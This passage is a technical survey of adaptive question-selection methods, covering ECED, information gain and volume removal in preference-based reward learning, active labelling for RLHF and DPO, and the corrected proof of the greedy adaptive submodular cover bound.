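One way to adapt EC² is to multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed answer under that hypothesis and measure how much the total edge weight falls. Chen, Hassani and Krause show with a small example why this is a bad way to choose questions. Three hypotheses have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two lead to the same conclusion. The edges to the third hypothesis weigh 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 0.24.

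Suppose one available question is a coin toss. Each answer has probability 1/2 under every hypothesis, so the toss gives no information about which hypothesis is true. Yet either answer multiplies each edge weight by 1/4 and lowers the total by 0.18. An error-free question that separates the first hypothesis from the other two lowers the total by only 0.112 on average, so the greedy rule would choose the coin toss.

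Equivalence class edge discounting (ECED) compares the observed answer with the most likely answer under each hypothesis. If the two agree, the hypothesis keeps its full weight. Otherwise ECED multiplies its weight by the ratio of the observed answer's probability to the most likely answer's probability under that hypothesis. With a 10% error rate, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If the answer is as random as a coin toss, the ratio is 1 and the hypothesis loses no weight. ECED also subtracts a correction from each question's score so that questions whose answers don't depend on the hypothesis score zero. It uses the discount only to choose questions, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer.

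For yes/no questions with the same error rate ε under every hypothesis, the proof shows that the score equals the gain EC² would calculate for error-free answers, multiplied by ((1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε))². This factor is 0.79 for an error rate of 10%, 0.11 for 40% and zero for 50%. In the earlier example with two treatments, EC² gave the fever question a score of 0.144 and the rash question 0.130. If patients were wrong about fevers 10% of the time and never about rashes, the fever question's score would drop to 0.114, and ECED would ask about the rash first.

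### The bound for ECED

The guarantee applies to yes/no questions whose error rates don't depend on the hypothesis. Let *n* be the number of hypotheses and ε the highest error rate of any question. Chen, Hassani and Krause prove that ECED reaches an error probability below δ within a constant times

*k*/(1 − 2ε)² × [log(*kn*/δ) · log(*n*/δ)]²

questions. Here *k* is the worst-case number of questions for the best policy that reaches a stricter limit, of order δ/(log *n* · log(1/δ))².

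The probability of a wrong conclusion doesn't have diminishing returns, so the proof tracks a related function that combines entropies and is small only when the error probability is small. Each question ECED chooses lowers this function by at least (1 − 2ε)²/16 of the largest gain available to EC² with error-free answers, apart from a small correction. EC² has diminishing returns, so this largest gain is at least 1/*k* of what the best policy could achieve with *k* error-free answers. Revealing which of a policy's answers were wrong can't raise its average error probability, so the comparison also holds for the best policy with errors.

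Because of the term (1 − 2ε)², the bound is about 1.6 times larger at an error rate of 10% than for error-free answers, and 25 times larger at 40%. The logarithms matter much more. With 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 5% and *k* = 10, the squared logarithmic term alone is about 15,000. With the proof's constants, the comparison policy can be wrong only about once in ten million cases. The bound therefore describes how the number of questions grows in very large problems, but gives no useful guarantee for a questionnaire of ordinary length.

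*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) gives nearly the best possible guarantees for persistent errors. The guarantees weaken gradually as the number of noisy answers per question or hypothesis increases. In experiments on identifying toxic chemicals and learning linear classifiers, the cost was very close to the information-theoretic minimum.

### Tests of ECED and a version for neural networks

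Chen, Hassani and Krause tested ECED on the six theories of risky choice from Ray's experiments, using about 16,000 lottery pairs and simulated subjects who made random errors. ECED and the simple adaptation of EC² performed about equally well. Both did much better than choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about each theory's parameters as well as about which theory was right.

The methods differed more clearly on the film task, which had 20 possible conclusions. Simulated users often made mistakes when two films suited them almost equally well. Over 1,000 trials, ECED made fewer errors than every other method for the same number of questions. The simple adaptation did badly, probably because it chose questions with noisy answers, as in the coin-toss example. ECED reached zero error after about 12 questions when the simulated users made almost no mistakes, but it needed many more questions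 when they made mistakes more often.

ECED has to consider every hypothesis, which is impossible when each hypothesis is a setting of all the weights in a neural network. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2021) estimates the score from random pairs of networks that fit the labels so far. A pair counts as an edge only if the two networks disagree on more than a certain share of the unlabelled examples. The method lowers this threshold as accuracy improves, so early queries separate very different networks and later queries separate similar ones. It did better than existing methods on several standard datasets, sometimes by a large margin.

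### When information gain works despite errors

Many programs choose the question with the largest information gain. For error-free yes/no questions, this rule has the same guarantee as GBS. That guarantee doesn't extend to answers with random errors, because such answers don't eliminate any hypotheses. Information gain isn't adaptive submodular, and a single surprising answer can more than double it.

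Suppose a patient has a common illness with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. The doctor can order two tests that should be positive for the common illness and negative for the rare one. Each result is correct 90% of the time, independently of the other. The information gain of a test is the entropy of its result minus the entropy of its error. At the start, a positive result has probability 0.82, so either test's information gain is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits. The table shows the second test's information gain after the first result.

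| First result | Probability of this result | Common illness then has probability | Gain of second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.03 bits |
| negative | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |

The surprising result leaves the doctor completely undecided, which raises the second test's information gain. On average that gain falls from 0.21 to 0.12 bits, but adaptive submodularity requires that it never rise after any particular result. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to information gain. The greedy rule still makes no mistake in this example, because the two tests are equally good.

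*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015), by Chen, Hassani, Karbasi and Krause, proves that greedy selection can come close to the largest possible information gain for a fixed number of questions, even with persistent errors. The answers must be independent once the hidden fact is known, which is true of the two test results but not of the clerk's binary digits. The result also depends on a separability condition on the errors, and the paper gives examples in which separability is too low and greedy selection fails to choose informative questions.

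Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, bound the average number of questions instead. They assume that, at every stage, the chosen yes/no question has a probability of "yes" within *w* of one half. Let *h*(*p*) be the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability *p*, and *H* the entropy of the prior. If answers are error-free, greedy selection by information gain needs at most *H*/*h*(½ + *w*) questions on average, and no policy can average fewer than *H*.

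For identifying one of 200 bird species from visible features, *H* was 7.64 bits and *w* was 0.22. The new bound is 8.93 questions, compared with 162 for Dasgupta's general bound, and the greedy rule needed 7.70. The new bound is tighter because it uses information about the available questions, but finding *w* requires simulating the greedy rule.

If each answer is wrong independently with probability ε, the bound becomes *H*/(*h*(½ + *w*) − *h*(ε)). For *w* = 0.2, an error rate of 10% raises the bound from 1.13*H* to 2.43*H*. The bound also assumes that some question always comes close to an even split. This fails once one hypothesis is almost certain, because the answers are then predictable apart from errors. With these numbers, the guarantee covers confidence levels only up to about 96%.

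### Three greedy rules and the worst case

With more than two possible answers, information gain can do badly even without errors. Cuong, Lee and Ye (2014), in *Near-optimal Adaptive Pool-based Active Learning with General Loss*, study a program that may ask for the labels of *k* examples from a pool. A hypothesis is a complete list of labels, so the information gain of a question is the entropy of its answer. They compare three common rules, each with its own measure of success.

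| Rule | Question it chooses | Measure of success | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | largest entropy of the answer | entropy of all the answers received | no constant share |
| Maximum Gibbs error | largest 1 − Σ *p*², where *p* is each answer's probability | probability eliminated on average | 63% |
| Least confidence | least probable top answer | probability eliminated in the worst case | 63% |

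The Gibbs error is the expected elimination that GBS uses. If every question is yes/no, all three rules choose the same questions, so GBS has both 63% guarantees. With more answers, each rule can choose a different question. Suppose question 1 has two equally likely answers, question 2 has answers with probabilities 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and question 3 has one answer with probability 0.68 and eight with probability 0.04 each. Least confidence chooses question 1, Gibbs error chooses question 2, and entropy chooses question 3.

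Maximum entropy has no constant guarantee because it can keep choosing unpredictable but irrelevant questions. Suppose many unrelated questions each have eight equally likely answers, worth 3 bits. A key question has four equally likely answers, worth 2 bits, and each answer points to a different group of questions. Every question in the right group has 256 equally likely answers, worth 8 bits, while those in the other groups always have the same answer. Before the program asks the key question, a question from any group is worth only 2.8 bits, so maximum entropy chooses the unrelated questions and collects 30 bits from ten of them. Starting with the key question would give 2 + 9 × 8 = 74 bits. Cuong and colleagues use this kind of construction to make the greedy method's share of the best possible total as small as they like.

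Their guarantee for least confidence follows from a worst-case theorem. The theorem requires the objective to be monotone and submodular for every fixed set of answers, and its value to depend only on the answers received so far. The greedy rule scores each question by its gain under the least helpful answer and picks the question with the highest score. Like the 1978 proof for sets, the proof tracks a shrinking gap, but it adds an adversary who gives the least helpful answers to the best policy's questions. Even then, one of those questions must close at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap.

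Under these measures, a list of labels counts as entirely wrong if one label is wrong. Cuong and colleagues therefore extended the Gibbs rule to other losses, such as the number of wrong labels. The average-case version may lose adaptive submodularity, but a worst-case version based on the total remaining loss keeps the 63% guarantee. In their experiments with two possible labels, where the three standard rules coincide, this worst-case version did better than those rules on most problems.

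## Learning rewards from human comparisons: where the guarantees stop, from 2017

A robot that drives a car or clears a table needs a reward function, a formula that scores its possible movements the way its user would. Few people can write such a formula, rate a manoeuvre with a number or guide a many-jointed robot arm through a demonstration, but most can say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore had a program learn the reward function from comparisons. The program chose each comparison with a greedy rule called volume removal. There is a theoretical bound for the quantity this rule maximises, but that quantity can grow while the program learns nothing about the user.

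### Comparing two drives

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), a person sees two short simulated drives near another car and picks the better one. Four features describe each drive: how well the car keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the program has to learn the weights.

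Suppose a person gives speed a weight of 0.6 and distance from the other car a weight of 0.8. Drive A is 2 units faster than drive B but passes 1 unit closer to the other car. A's reward is higher by 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so under the Bradley-Terry model the person picks A about 60% of the time.

The program represents its beliefs by a random sample of weight vectors. After each answer, it multiplies each vector's probability by the probability of that answer under those weights. Volume removal leaves out the usual rescaling, so the total probability, or volume, shrinks with every answer. The program looks for the pair of drives that would remove the most volume even if the person gave the less helpful answer. It designs both drives with a numerical optimiser that adjusts the starting positions, steering and acceleration.

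In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't design their own drives. They then tested it with real people. According to Bıyık and Sadigh, the bound guarantees that a program asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy will remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy removes. To guarantee 95%, the program must ask about three times as many.

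### Ten questions at a time

Designing a pair took 79 seconds on average in the driving task and up to 189 seconds in others, too long for a person to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to about four to six seconds per question by choosing ten questions at once. Their program generates 500,000 random pairs in advance, scores them and keeps the best 200. The ten highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical, so the most successful version repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with the lower score, until ten are left.

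In a test with noisy simulated answers, the method that chose questions one at a time needed the fewest, followed by this batch method, and random selection did worst. But in simulations of landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, the one-at-a-time method did poorly. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser got stuck on mediocre questions, which the batch methods avoid because they choose from a list. They acknowledge that the comparison of computing times is also uneven, because only the batch methods used a ready-made list.

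Their theorem for batches of *b* questions requires *b* times as many questions for the same guarantee, because the proof assumes that each batch contains the best single question and that the other *b* − 1 remove nothing. To guarantee 95% of what the best strategy removes with ten questions, the program would need about 300 questions in batches of ten.

Ten people also answered 150 questions from the batch method. About 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 for tossing the ball. Most wanted similar driving, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses. No group answered randomly chosen questions, so the study doesn't show how much the selection rule helped. A later version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Anari, 2024), fills the batches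 using determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour varied sets.

### What the volume measures

The volume left after some answers has a simple meaning. If *p*(*w*) is the prior probability of a weight vector *w*, the answers *q*₁ to *q*ₖ leave it with

*p*(*w*) · P(*q*₁ | *w*) · … · P(*q*ₖ | *w*).

This is the probability that the person has these weights and gives these answers. Summing over all weight vectors gives the probability of the answers, so the volume removed is 1 minus that probability.

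Each complete pattern of answers can be treated as a hypothesis, like the noisy copies in equivalence-class edge cutting. Each new answer eliminates the patterns that contradict it, and the volume removed is their total probability. Volume removal is therefore generalized binary search over patterns of answers. If *a* is the probability of the answers so far followed by "first", and *b* is the probability of the same answers followed by "second", the expected gain is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), as before. The objective is adaptive submodular, and for any fixed list of pairs, greedy selection removes at least 63% of the volume that the best policy removes with the same number of questions.

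But a pattern of answers includes the person's slips and arbitrary choices as well as their preferences. The greedy rule in effect picks questions to learn how the person would answer every question on the list, and it scores an answer that depends on chance as highly as one that depends on the weights.

### Why two identical drives are an optimal question

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They used the expected volume removed, which for a question with *K* options is

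1 − Σ P(*q*)²,

where P(*q*) is the overall probability that the person picks option *q*. The probabilities sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/*K*, and the score is at most 1 − 1/*K*. A question reaches this limit when all its options are equally likely to be picked. If the options are identical, the person can only choose at random, so each has probability 1/*K* whatever the weights are. No question can score higher, yet the answer multiplies every weight vector's probability by the same 1/*K*, so after rescaling nothing has changed.

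Asking about ten pairs of identical drives removes 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%, of the volume, the most that any ten two-option questions can remove on average. A program that asked only about identical drives would learn nothing, yet it would achieve 100% of the best possible value, well above the guaranteed 63%.

The table compares a pair of identical drives with two useful pairs. In the useful pairs, the weights determine which drive the person prefers, and the person picks that drive 95% of the time.

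| Pair | Share of weights favouring the first drive | Chance of "first" | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drives | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Clear choice, even split | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Clear choice, uneven split | 60% | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.69 bits |

Volume removal gives the identical drives the same score as the clear choice with an even split, and a higher score than the clear choice with an uneven split. Chen, Hassani and Krause described the same problem in 2016, using the coin toss that appeared to cut more edges than a real question. The printed proof by Bıyık and colleagues squares the answer probabilities for each weight vector before averaging them, whereas their program averages first. Identical options get the highest score either way, but squaring first would give an error-free clear choice a score of zero, which contradicts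 an example in the same paper.

Comparing nearly identical drives can also cause trouble. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which usually stopped at a question that was better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. A more powerful optimiser would have found the useless questions.

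A shortcut in the 2018 paper could also hide the defect. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, exp(*d*)), where *d* is the reward of the chosen drive minus that of the rejected one. This lowers the probability of only those weight vectors that favour the rejected drive, by the same discount as in equivalence class edge discounting (ECED). If a program also used this formula to score its questions, a question comparing identical drives would remove no volume, because *d* is zero for either answer. But the remaining volume would no longer equal the probability of the answers, so the argument for the 63% guarantee wouldn't apply. The theorem for batches disregards the error from this shortcut.

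### Information gain and easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing questions by information gain instead, which equals the entropy of the answer minus its average entropy once the weights are known. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer, and subtracting the second penalises questions that the person would find hard to answer. A question comparing two identical drives scores zero, the lowest possible value. Computing information gain takes about as long as computing volume removal.

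They also tested an "About Equal" option. The person then picks a drive only if the difference is noticeable, and a parameter δ sets how large the difference must be. With the paper's value of δ = 1, the answers to a question about identical drives have probabilities 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, so the volume removed is 0.64. The maximum for three answers is 0.67, so identical drives are no longer optimal. But they still score higher than a perfectly clear choice with an even split, which scores 0.50 because nobody would answer "About Equal".

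In simulations of four tasks with 100 random users each, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal, with or without the extra option. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal and slightly fewer than random questions.

In the user study, 15 people did the simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, and 12 watched a real Fetch robot reach for an object. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each one. People rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). With volume removal they more often said that they couldn't tell the options apart, a significant difference in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end, they saw the best drive or toss according to the weights learned with each rule, and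 preferred the one based on information gain in both tasks (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that information gain is the better of the two rules for real people, but it doesn't show how much better either one is than random questions.

### What is proved about information gain

Bıyık and colleagues state that greedy selection by information gain has a guarantee like the one for volume removal. Their proof relies on the information in a set of answers having diminishing returns as the set grows. This is true on average if the answers are independent once the weights are known. It supports a guarantee for a list of questions chosen in advance, but not for a program that uses earlier answers to choose the next question, because information gain isn't adaptive submodular, as the example with the two medical tests showed.

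*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal, Bıyık and colleagues, 2024) reports that no guarantee is known for this rule. The closest result is the 2015 theorem on information gain with persistent errors, but it depends on a separability condition that neither paper checks for preference questions.

The same gap affects a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues recommend stopping when even the best question provides less information than it costs. They state that this is optimal, but their proof covers only fixed lists of further questions. In the medical example, either test provides 0.21 bits at first, but after a surprising result from one test (probability 0.18), the other provides 0.53 bits. If each test costs the equivalent of 0.22 bits, the rule stops immediately. A doctor who orders one test, and the other only after a surprising result, gains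 on average about 0.05 bits more than the testing costs. The rule can therefore stop too early, although it is easy to apply and worked well in their simulations.

### Imperfect search and wrong answer models

The theorems for volume removal assume that the program finds the best question, but numerical optimisers for continuous movements may not find it. For questions with two options, the loss is easy to bound. A question whose first option has probability *p* removes, on average, a share of 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the remaining volume, which is at most half. If *p* is 0.7, the question removes at least 84% as much volume as the best available question, and the guarantee drops from 63% to 57%. Imperfect search is therefore a minor problem for the theorem, but it matters more for information gain, where a low score could mean either that little is left to learn or that the optimiser missed a good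 question. Choosing from a long list of random pairs avoids the optimiser, but then the program can only find the best question on that list.

An incorrect model of how people answer is a more serious problem. Suppose a program assumes that people pick their preferred option 95% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. After three answers that favour one weight vector over another, the program calculates odds of 19³, or 6,859 to 1, when they should be 27 to 1. It then stops testing a distinction that is far from settled. The guarantee for inaccurate priors helps little, because it depends on the ratio between assumed and true probabilities, and errors in this ratio multiply with every answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

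One remedy is to learn the answer model and the weights together. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users whose threshold δ for noticing a difference varied between 0 and 2. The program learned faster when it was given each user's threshold, but even when it had to estimate δ, offering "About Equal" was better than forcing a choice.

The features can also be wrong. If a passenger cares about sudden braking and no feature measures it, no weights will describe that passenger correctly, however well the program chooses its questions. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) addressed this in a driving task by training a neural network on the comparisons to supply another feature. The extended model predicted people's choices better than the hand-written features alone. But a model that learns features has many more parameters, and the guarantees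 for choosing questions assume that the set of possible models is known from the start.

### Precise weights and good behaviour

Even with a correct model, some uncertainty about the reward weights doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a car has three possible routes, and one of them is best for every weight on speed between 0.2 and 0.7. Once the weight is known to lie in this range, a more precise estimate can't change the route. Choosing questions by information gain may still lead to more questions about that weight, because information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike. The same happens when a feature matters only in rare situations, or when people judge movements in a simulator and the robot later works somewhere else.

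Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what counts as a good match between two reward functions, such as ranking a set of movements similarly. The true reward is unknown, so the program draws two weight vectors at random from its posterior and measures how well they match. It then asks the question expected to raise the average match the most. When all plausible weights lead to the same behaviour, further questions cannot improve the match, even if the weights themselves are uncertain.

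They tested this in three settings where the questions came from one domain and the program had to apply the reward in another:

- In artificial data with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new domain.
- A simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, and the reward was for another.
- In a language task, simulated users compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary advice, and the program then had to judge comments from a forum on philosophy.

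Selection by expected match beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. In the language task, however, the version that targeted the ranking of comments scored worse on that measure than another version did. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because greedy selection ignores later questions. All the answers came from simulated users who followed the assumed model, and about 95% of the answers were correct.

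The 63% guarantee applies to this method if the expected match is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. Ellis and colleagues state this condition but don't show that their measures meet it, and at least one simple measure doesn't. That measure counts two weight vectors as a match only when they belong to the same class. The average match is then the score maximised by EffECXtive, the fast approximation to edge cutting, and that score lacks diminishing returns.

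Measuring success is difficult for the same reason. Many studies report how closely the learned weights align with the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora reviewed the common measures for reward learning and used a worst-case analysis and several examples to show that they can fail to indicate how well the robot behaves.

### Choosing labels for language models

Language model developers collect many more comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer then either trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to train the language model, or trains the language model on the labels directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Expert labels are expensive, so a program that selects the most useful pairs could save a lot of money.

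Most selection methods with proven guarantees use D-optimal design, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* applies it to DPO by treating all but the last layer of the language model as fixed, which leaves only *d* unknown weights. With *n* labels, the error in the predicted log-odds of a preference is of order *d*/√*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the prompts and responses are sufficiently varied, and it allows only one label per prompt, which is realistic. It shows that the error shrinks as labels are added, but not that the method needs fewer labels than random selection.

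Other methods of this type differ in what they select. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses both the conversation and the person who labels it. It also argues that designs may not be optimal if they ignore how the information in a label depends on the probability of the answer. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends a classical theorem on optimal designs from single items to ranked lists.

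Fixing most of the network is a strong simplification. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of the whole model, which describes how each response's implied reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The method selects the pair whose two gradients differ most in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. In each round, the latest version of the model generates new responses. To save memory, the method compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers. It also rescales the gradients to equal magnitude, because long responses tend to have smaller gradients and it would otherwise favour short ones.

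Lin and colleagues prove that this measure of uncertainty bounds the error in the estimated reward difference between two responses. The proof covers very wide networks of a simple type, and they argue that the result extends to the transformers used in language models. In their experiments, the method did better than existing ones on several models and datasets. However, it selects the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, even if it is already clear which response is preferred. Zhao and Jun criticize designs that consider only the width of the plausible range for this reason.

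Zhao and Jun also criticise a common measure of success, the gap in quality between the best response and the one the reward model ranks first. A reward model can rank the best of three responses first every time, and so have a gap of zero, while putting the other two in the wrong order. A small gap therefore doesn't ensure that the model ranks a mediocre response above a bad one.

The word "greedy" can be misleading in this literature. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), it means that the program acts on its current estimate of the reward, without adding a bonus or penalty for uncertain responses. The paper's theorems don't concern choosing the most informative comparison.

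### When random selection does better

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules under equal conditions. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote responses, and each rule chose two of them for comparison. A separate language model, instead of people, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. The rules that needed reward predictions used a group of small networks, whose disagreement indicated how uncertain the predictions were.

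Melikidze and colleagues then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The table shows how much the fine-tuned model's average score on four tests rose, and how much a separately trained reward model's score rose on its own test. They regard differences of at least 0.008 as meaningful for the fine-tuned model and at least 0.02 for the reward model.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
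|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a strong response and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | one that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
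| DeltaQwen | always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all have theoretical guarantees, but they did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For the reward model, only InfoMax matched random selection. The guarantees cover finding the best response, or choosing good ones along the way, with few comparisons. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did find good responses, but they often compared two strong ones, and the model learned little from those comparisons.

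Melikidze and colleagues' two rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, select for large differences in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000, which is the basis for the claim that one sixth of the labels can be enough. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full original dataset. The rules reduced only the number of labels, since the 30 models still had to write responses to every prompt.

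By the earlier rules, pairs with a large quality gap look like poor questions. If the program is 95% sure which response will win, the answer removes only 9.5% of the remaining volume and yields at most 0.29 bits. These pairs are useful because DPO learns from the texts as well as the label, by making the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. The clearest example is DeltaQwen, which uses no labels and treats the larger model's response as better, yet had the highest average for fine-tuning. But it did worst for the reward model and lost its advantage with two alternatives to DPO. With those alternatives, random selection did surprisingly well when there were many labels.

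Zhao and Jun's rule instead concentrates on near-ties, because it has to get every pair on a fixed list right. Melikidze and colleagues can choose among 435 pairs for each prompt and want a better language model, so they don't need to settle the near-ties. Their ranking of the rules might not hold with human labels, because a single judge with fixed criteria is probably more consistent than a group of people.

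## The bound on the number of questions: a failed proof and its repair, 2017 to 2024

The 63% guarantee concerns a fixed number of questions. A doctor who has to complete a diagnosis needs a different one, because the number of questions then varies from patient to patient. In 2011, Golovin and Krause stated such a bound for objectives that reach the same maximum *Q* whatever the hidden truth is. Greedy selection, they claimed, reaches *Q* at an average cost of at most

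ln(*Q*/η) + 1

times the lowest possible average cost. Here η is the smallest possible last step, so any value above *Q* − η is already *Q*. If the value counts whole objects, η is 1 and the formula becomes 1 + ln *Q*, as in the classical result for sets.

In a search for a threshold among 1,024 equally likely positions, where the value is the fraction of positions eliminated, *Q* is 1,023/1,024 and η is 1/1,024, so the factor is about 7.9. The best policy needs ten questions, so the claimed bound for greedy selection is an average of about 79.

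The proof contained an error. Harris and Nagarajan (2024) then showed in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* that the claim itself is false. A bound four times as large holds for a slightly narrower class of objectives.

### Knowing when to stop

Besides adaptive submodularity, the claim required strong adaptive monotonicity, which means that no individual answer may lower the expected value.

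The bound also assumed that the problem is self-certifying, meaning that the observations always show whether a policy has reached the full value. Diagnosis with error-free answers has this property, because the doctor can see when only one illness remains possible. A problem without it is a pipe leaking behind one of ten panels, each equally likely, where a plumber can seal panels but can't tell whether the leak has stopped. The plumber has to seal all ten to be sure, even if the first was the right one.

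For problems of this second kind, Golovin and Krause claimed a factor of ln(*Q*/(δη)) + 1, where δ is the probability of the least likely hidden state. For the plumber, δ is 0.1 and the factor is 3.3. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, they also proved by a reduction from set cover that no efficient method can guarantee a factor much below ln(*Q*/(δη)) for these problems.

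### Where the proof breaks

The 2011 proof bounds greedy selection's cost per unit of value. It considers a greedy run paused just before its expected value passes some level *x*. At least *Q* − *x* of value is still missing, and the best policy, started afresh at this point, would supply it. If that policy's expected cost given the answers so far is *C*, adaptive submodularity implies that some question gains at least (*Q* − *x*)/*C* per unit of cost. Greedy selection's cost per unit of value is therefore at most *C*/(*Q* − *x*). The proof then averages *C* over all the pauses, assumes that this average equals the best policy's average cost, and adds up the cost per unit of value from 0 to *Q*, which produces the logarithm.

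Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, found that the averaging step can fail. They came to it through a bound for emergency diagnosis by Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott, which relied on the theorem. In their example, five equally likely patients have five different diseases, and greedy selection produces this tree:

```
Test 1
├─ 0: patients 1, 2, 3 (value 0.68), then test 2
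│       ├─ 1: patients 1, 3 (value 0.88), then test 3
│       └─ 0: patient 2 (value 1)
└─ 1: patients 4, 5 (value 0.88), then test 2
```

Let *x* be 0.92. The run for patient 2 pauses at the group of patients 1, 2 and 3, because the next test takes it straight to 1. The runs for patients 1 and 3 pause one test later, at the group of just those two. The proof assumed that the groups where runs pause never overlap, but patients 1 and 3 belong to both groups.

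The best policy uses three tests for patients 1 and 3 and two for everyone else, an average of 2.4. Nan and Saligrama's calculation counts patients 1 and 3 twice, which gives 3.6. Weighting each group by the runs that pause there gives 2.53, which is still too high. The example invalidates the proof but not the claim, since the greedy tree is optimal here.

### Two replacements

In their 2017 revision, Golovin and Krause squared the factor, making it (ln(*Q*/η) + 1)² for self-certifying problems, and added a condition called strong adaptive submodularity. It requires that, given everything the questioner knows now, asking a question earlier would have gained at least as much on average as asking it now. The condition holds whenever an adaptive submodular objective also has diminishing returns for every fixed set of answers. The second logarithm appears because, in the new proof, they give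 each question the best policy asks an artificial weight, and claim only that this weight is at most ln(*Q*/η) + 1 times the true one.

Esfandiari and colleagues dropped both strong conditions in 2019. If *n* questions of equal cost are available and the best policy asks *C* of them on average, their bound for greedy selection is

(*C* + 1) ln(*nQ*/η) + 1.

To prove it, they stop greedy selection once all the remaining gains are below a threshold. They set the threshold so that greedy selection asks (*C* + 1) ln(*nQ*/η) questions on average before stopping. An argument like the one for the 63% guarantee shows that the expected shortfall is then at most η/*n*. An unfinished run has a shortfall of at least η, so a run is unfinished with probability at most 1/*n*. Finishing it takes at most *n* more questions, which adds at most one to the average.

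The bound grows with *n*, so adding useless questions to the list weakens the guarantee. With unequal costs, the bound also grows with the logarithm of the highest cost.

Esfandiari and colleagues also corrected Golovin and Krause's claim that capping an objective preserves adaptive submodularity. It doesn't always, so a questioner who would settle for less than the full value can't always cap the objective at the lower target and apply the same theorem. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of box, one holding exactly one coin and the other holding none or two with equal probability, and a label shows which kind a box is. The expected number of coins is one before and after reading the label, so the objective is adaptive submodular. If the objective is capped at one coin, however, the expected gain from the box is 0.75 before the label is read and rises to 1 if the label shows exactly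 one coin, which violates adaptive submodularity.

### Comparing the chances of being unfinished

In 2022, Al-Thani and colleagues proved a factor of 4(1 + ln(*Q*/η)) for any costs and any number of questions. Their theorem requires adaptive submodularity and three other conditions: the value depends only on the answers received so far, further answers never lower it, and it always reaches *Q* once every question has been asked.

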